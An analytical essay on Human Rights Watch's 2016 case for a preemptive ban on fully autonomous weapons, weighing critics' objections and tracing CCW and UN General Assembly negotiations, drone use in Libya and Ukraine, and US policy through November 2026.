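Anderson and Waxman also objected to "meaningful human control" as a legal standard. They predicted that everyone would accept the phrase but mean different things by it, with the United States saying that its weapons already had such control and campaigners saying that no autonomous weapon could. They also argued that weapons should be judged under humanitarian law by their effects, so the law should not favor a human over a machine that does less harm. Human Rights Watch can answer that argument only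 with the moral claim that a person should make the decision to kill. That claim is the only one of its reasons for rejecting the four alternatives that rules out even a well-regulated and reliable autonomous weapon.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Contention 13 is that a ban is premature because the technology may improve. Human Rights Watch replied that governments rarely give up a weapon after investing heavily in it, especially if their rivals have it. It also warned that armies would discover many faults only when the machines failed in the field. Its main argument rests on the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

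Human Rights Watch found all three elements of the precautionary principle in this case. The harm to civilians would be serious, and it would be irreversible because the weapons would be difficult to get rid of once armies had them. There was scientific uncertainty because nobody could prove whether engineers would solve the legal problems. Prevention would be cost-effective because negotiating and implementing a treaty costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

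The third step leaves out the most serious harm a ban might do. Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomous weapons might one day spare civilians by identifying targets better or using less force, and that a ban on development would stop anyone from finding out. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before knowing what benefits it might bring. On this view, a ban also risks the lives of civilians whom better machines would have saved. The precautionary principle gives no way to choose between that risk and the risk of allowing the weapons.

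Human Rights Watch has two arguments that could break the tie. A treaty is easier to reverse than the spread of a cheap weapon, because members can amend it or withdraw. And a ban would give up only part of the possible benefit, because better sensors and target recognition could still help a human who makes the final decision. One of Anderson and Waxman's own examples supports this second argument. They say that in Libya in 2011 NATO's crewed aircraft were too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city. NATO asked for armed American drones, which people fly by remote control. The benefit that only full autonomy could provide is narrower, mainly arising when a human is too slow or a radio link fails. In 2016 anyone could only guess how many civilians it would save, but Human Rights Watch wrongly treated the number as zero by definition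 when it calculated what a ban would give up.

### Are blinding lasers a good precedent?

The main evidence that states can ban a weapon in advance is CCW Protocol IV, on lasers that blind people permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four preparatory meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. By 1995 China and the United States were developing such weapons. The ICRC warned that the lasers were about to go into large-scale production and would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so terrorists and criminals would soon have them too. Its publicity campaign used photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War.

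Human Rights Watch recounts that the United States would accept a protocol on blinding lasers only if it still allowed lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment, and that Japan and the European Union wanted similar assurances. The final text covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness as one of their combat functions. CCW members adopted it on 13 October 1995, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. No country, whether or not it joined the protocol, has used such a weapon in war.

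Crootof disputes that this success would carry over. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combined her own study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts into a list of 12 factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. A ban does better, for example, if:

- the weapon is ineffective, or other weapons can do the same job;
- its effects are well understood;
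- armies have not yet adopted it;
- the ban is narrow and clear;
- others can detect violations.

Blinding lasers fit the 12 factors well. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they kept lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Crootof thought that only one factor, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons are new, useful and potentially disruptive, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a weapon is acting autonomously. She compared them to crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban.

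Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* had anticipated part of this. It accepted that blinding lasers were one type of weapon that would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons were a broad class that might, and concluded that this made a ban more urgent. Human Rights Watch repeated the point in a sentence in 2016 without going through Crootof's list. This misses her objection, because armies will be less willing to give up a weapon the more it might transform war, even if there may also be more reason to ban it.

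Her factors are not strict conditions, however, since armies had used landmines for decades before most states banned them. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is also narrower than the proposed ban, though neither side stressed this. It prohibits use and transfer, but not development or production. Under contention 9, Human Rights Watch had given the need to cover development and production as a main reason for a new treaty. The protocol is good evidence that states will sometimes renounce a weapon early, but it is not a precedent for stopping research.

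### What counts as autonomous?

Contention 14 is the critics' argument that states must define the weapons before they negotiate. Human Rights Watch replied that earlier negotiations had left the legal definition until late. Diplomats began drafting the Mine Ban Treaty with a definition of antipersonnel mines borrowed from a CCW protocol, and were still arguing about it at the final conference. In February 2007 a group of states promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" without saying which ones, and settled the definition only in the last round of talks. Early drafts of the blinding lasers protocol also contained just the basic elements of a definition.

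Human Rights Watch said that states already shared a rough idea of what autonomous weapons were. In April 2016, at least 25 states described the technology as still emerging, more than 30 spoke of lethal weapons, and at least 13 discussed control over selecting and engaging targets. This was probably enough to start negotiating, but the agreement was limited, because states used phrases as different as "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "human involvement".

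They also disagreed about whether the weapons already existed. Human Rights Watch said they did not, because it classed missile defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome as automatic. Anderson and Waxman counted the same systems as autonomous weapons already in service. Anderson added that the role of their human supervisors may be more "decorative" than real, since incoming missiles arrive too fast for human judgment. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, also held that autonomous weapons already existed, and complained that nobody had yet defined autonomy coherently for the law of war.

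If missile defences count as autonomous, the ban is not preemptive, the comparison with blinding lasers is much weaker, and governments would have to give up systems that protect their ships and cities. If they count as automatic, Human Rights Watch can exempt them, but manufacturers will then want their next weapon to count as automatic too.

The boundary is just as hard to draw for weapons that target people. Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. In the first version, it points out possible threats and a soldier decides whether to fire. In the second, it fires unless the soldier objects. In the third, it fires by itself but requests permission when it predicts too much harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch would allow the first and ban the third. Whether it would allow the second depends on how much time and information the soldier has,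 which may vary from one attack to the next. Landmine negotiators also argued about difficult cases, but they could settle many of them by examining the device. Negotiators of a ban on killer robots would also have to know how an army trains its soldiers and how many robots each one supervises.

"Making the Case" lists as Contention 15 the objection that a ban would hold back useful technology such as self-driving cars. Human Rights Watch replied that the ban would cover only work on technology that could be used solely for fully autonomous weapons or was explicitly intended for them. Governments could not commission such weapons or convert civilian machines into them. Civilian robots and remotely controlled armed drones would remain legal. The ban on blinding lasers, Protocol IV, offers some reassurance because it did not prevent progress in using lasers for weapons guidance or eye surgery.

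The proposed ban would still allow weapons that fire only when a person decides to, which makes it easier to accept but also easier to evade. An army could legally develop a drone that finds, identifies and tracks targets, then waits for a person to press a button. Removing the button might take only a software update. Human Rights Watch wanted to act early because weapons are hard to give up once they are in arsenals, but under its proposal armies could already have almost all the technology for a fully autonomous weapon.

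### Would enough states join?

"Making the Case" disputes Contention 16, that a ban is unrealistic and would not work. Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and recalled that opponents had often said the landmine and cluster munition treaties would never happen. It also cited the 2015 open letter from AI researchers, opinion surveys and growing diplomatic interest.

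By November 2016, 14 states supported a ban. Seven were in Latin America (Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and Nicaragua), four were in Africa (Algeria, Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe), and the other three were Pakistan, the State of Palestine and the Holy See. That was about a fifth of the 67 countries that had given their views at international meetings by that spring, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). It was a respectable start for a campaign three and a half years old, but far from the consensus required among the CCW's members, which numbered 123 in December 2016 by SIPRI's count.

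Anderson and Waxman predicted that a ban would attract plenty of support but have "little traction" with the countries most likely to build the weapons. Even those that joined would be tempted to cheat, because so much of the technology also has civilian uses and each would suspect the others. They called the landmine treaty, which the United States never joined, an exception in the history of weapons bans. Supporters negotiated that treaty and the one on cluster munitions outside the CCW, in forums where a single objector could not block them.

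Human Rights Watch answered that stigma would influence countries that stayed out of a ban. Blinding lasers provide some evidence for this, but they cause a distinctive and horrifying injury. Someone killed by an autonomous weapon may have the same wounds as someone killed by a drone with a human operator, so outsiders might not know there was anything to condemn.

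## What became of the proposed ban, December 2016 to November 2026

*Making the Case* called on governments to ban the weapons by treaty and in national law, and to hold formal talks in Geneva. The members of the CCW agreed to the talks within a week, creating the GGE by consensus on 16 December 2016 with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill as chair for 2017. Human Rights Watch (2016) called this a major step toward negotiations for a ban. Five Latin American states joined the call for a ban, raising the total from 14 to 19, and China said for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument.

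The report probably deserves little credit for the group. It came out three days before the conference opened, but states had already recommended considering such a group in April, and many had backed the idea by September. The topics for the group's first year also came from the April meeting, according to *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) by Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself. The campaign deserves more credit, because its members had been asking for the group since 2014. But states conceded little, giving the group two weeks of meetings in 2017, which the campaign called the "bare minimum" for credible progress.

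### A decade of talks by consensus

Any member of the group could block a decision, as in the CCW itself. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Human Rights Watch had made the same point under contention 3, but the principle does not establish whom a court should convict when a weapon goes wrong.

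The next review conference, in December 2021, went badly for supporters of a treaty. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel opposed any binding restrictions. Members gave the group just ten days of meetings in 2022 and told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The US representative called this "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

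In 2023 members gave the group the narrower task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft known as the rolling text and revised it from session to session. By December 2025 the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that states could start negotiating and settle the definition later. Instead, states spent nine years reaching a provisional description and never started negotiating.

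Human control was just as contentious. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that delegates were still debating in September 2025 what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. The phrase combines the Pentagon's word, "judgment", with the campaigners' word, "control". It also replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which lets the required amount of control vary from case to case. At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

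According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that 128 states backed it. States disagreed about what they had accepted. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded instead that the text, though it understated the progress made, was a "sufficient foundation for launching negotiations".

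### The search for another forum

Human Rights Watch had lost patience with the CCW well before then. *An Agenda for Action*, its November 2022 report with the Harvard clinic, urged states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, either in an independent process like those that produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties or through the UN General Assembly. Both routes would let a majority outvote objectors. Human Rights Watch's one successful recommendation from 2016 had been to hold formal talks inside the CCW, and the 2022 report in effect admitted that those talks would not produce a treaty.

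In November 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on killer robots by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time. It passed by 161 votes to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).

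In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". That resolution won 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the figure was 163, according to the same group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has barely changed since 2023, partly because it was already so high. Human Rights Watch had proposed treaty negotiations in the assembly, but none of these resolutions opened them.

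### From one ban to a mixed treaty

Human Rights Watch also changed its proposal for the treaty. In August 2018, in *Heed the Call*, it and the Harvard clinic still wanted a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Their *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, from October 2020, instead proposed a general duty on states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It also proposed bans on weapons that by their nature operate without such control and on weapons that use sensor data to target people. Other weapons that select and engage targets by sensor would remain legal, subject to rules that keep a person in control, such as limits on where and for how long they may operate.

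This was a concession. Under contentions 2 and 11, Human Rights Watch had dismissed limits on place and purpose, arguing that armies would break them under pressure, but four years later it relied on similar limits for a whole class of weapons. It kept the same combination of prohibitions and regulations in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which covers policing as well as war. By September 2026 it described the goal as a binding instrument to "govern the use" of autonomous weapons.

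The new design, a mixed treaty, also removes the need to exempt missile defences such as Phalanx by labelling them "automatic". A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles can be autonomous and still lawful, provided its crew keeps it within the rules. The mixed treaty is stricter in one respect, because it would forbid a machine from targeting people even if it did so accurately.

Politics probably contributed to the change. Human Rights Watch counted 30 states in favour of a ban in August 2020, out of 97 that had spoken publicly on the subject. A treaty that allowed some autonomous weapons could appeal to governments that wanted new rules without giving up their air defences.

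The ICRC took a similar position in May 2021. It recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended requiring human supervision and limiting their targets, how long and where they operate, and the situations in which armies may use them. In an August 2026 working paper, it set out elements for a legally binding instrument (ICRC 2026).

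Human Rights Watch and the ICRC differ mainly in their test for the first prohibition. Human Rights Watch asks whether a person has meaningful control, while the ICRC asks whether the user can foresee what the weapon will do. The ICRC's test is easier to apply because engineers can measure how often a weapon behaves unexpectedly. The two organisations' language has also become more similar. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

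The ICRC's approach has spread to the UN. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called in November 2026 for prohibitions on weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. He wanted binding rules to "regulate" autonomous weapons, so the headline's "global ban" describes the 2016 proposal better than it describes the treaty under discussion in 2026.

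### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by the end of the year. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

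They appeared to have the numbers. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate by August, 66 of them CCW members. Midway through the conference it published a higher figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which covered states that supported a binding protocol or were open to one. The campaign's totals vary a good deal with the question:

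| Position in 2026 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Voted for the First Committee's resolution in October | 163 |
| Favour a legally binding instrument | 130 |
| Supported or were open to a binding protocol at the conference | 98 |
| Ready to negotiate by August | More than 70 |
| Oppose a legally binding instrument | About a dozen |

An advocacy group compiled these figures, and a government that is "open to" a protocol may lose interest when it sees the text. Still, even the lowest count of supporters is several times the number of opponents. Negotiations would very probably have begun in a forum that made decisions by vote.

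The CCW does not work that way. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week.

Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but Rauf's account of the final wording matches his. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol",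 which nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase Guterres had used in his message to the conference. Both were removed by half past three, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

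Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate is a small advance on earlier ones. In 2021 members asked the GGE to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 they asked for "elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. But they have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and any one of them can still block it.

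Russia did the most to weaken the wording. According to Løvold, delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Advocacy groups quoted by ABC News also put most of the blame on Russia. The United States would accept only a nonbinding agreement. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding text. So even if Russia had changed its position, that would not have been enough to produce a treaty that the United States would join.

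Supporters of a treaty now disagree about timing. Løvold wants them to leave the CCW. Rauf expects them to see what happens over the next two years before starting their own version of the Oslo Process, the negotiations that led to the cluster munitions treaty. They could adopt a treaty this way without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia.

### Autonomous weapons in Libya and Ukraine

When the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was created, Human Rights Watch wrote that the weapons "have not yet been developed". Its arms director, Steve Goose, warned that once they existed there would be "no stopping them". The group's chair has since told diplomats that they began with "a concern of the future" which is now "a topic of today", according to remarks published in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The technology has moved in that direction, but the evidence that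 machines have chosen human targets by themselves is weaker than many headlines suggest.

The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones in 2020 to hunt down retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as one of the lethal autonomous weapons involved. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked anyone in that mode, and it identified no victim. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Nobody has published battlefield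 evidence that settles the matter.

The evidence from Ukraine is better, and it mostly concerns partial autonomy. Both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*. In the best-documented arrangement, a pilot finds a target on a video feed and locks the drone onto it. Software then steers the drone for the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

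A person still chooses the target in that arrangement, so such a drone would not be a fully autonomous weapon under the 2016 definition. It could become one if it searched for its own targets after losing contact. Human Rights Watch said little in 2016 about the advantage of a weapon that needs no communications link, but that advantage has convinced engineers in Ukraine to hand part of the attack to software.

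Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few cases, but not on a wide scale, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. This is a cautious claim from people with good reason to make a stronger one. News coverage often fails to separate these drones from those whose pilots choose the targets. Deen, for instance, begins with the "growing deployment of autonomous weapons" and then describes drone attacks in Ukraine and Sudan without saying whether software or a pilot chose the targets. Drone casualties show how important drones have become, but we can infer very little from them about how many drones act alone.

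### US policy since 2016

No major military power has passed the national ban on killer robots that *Making the Case* requested. The United States has kept its policy of allowing such weapons if they pass a special review. The Pentagon's January 2023 revision of its directive kept the 2012 standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each target. The revision also added a working group to advise the senior officials who review the weapons, and required the weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for AI. The review is more demanding than ordinary procurement, but it still lets officials approve weapons that Human Rights Watch wanted governments to outlaw.

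In 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. A court in California had earlier found a parallel designation unconstitutional.
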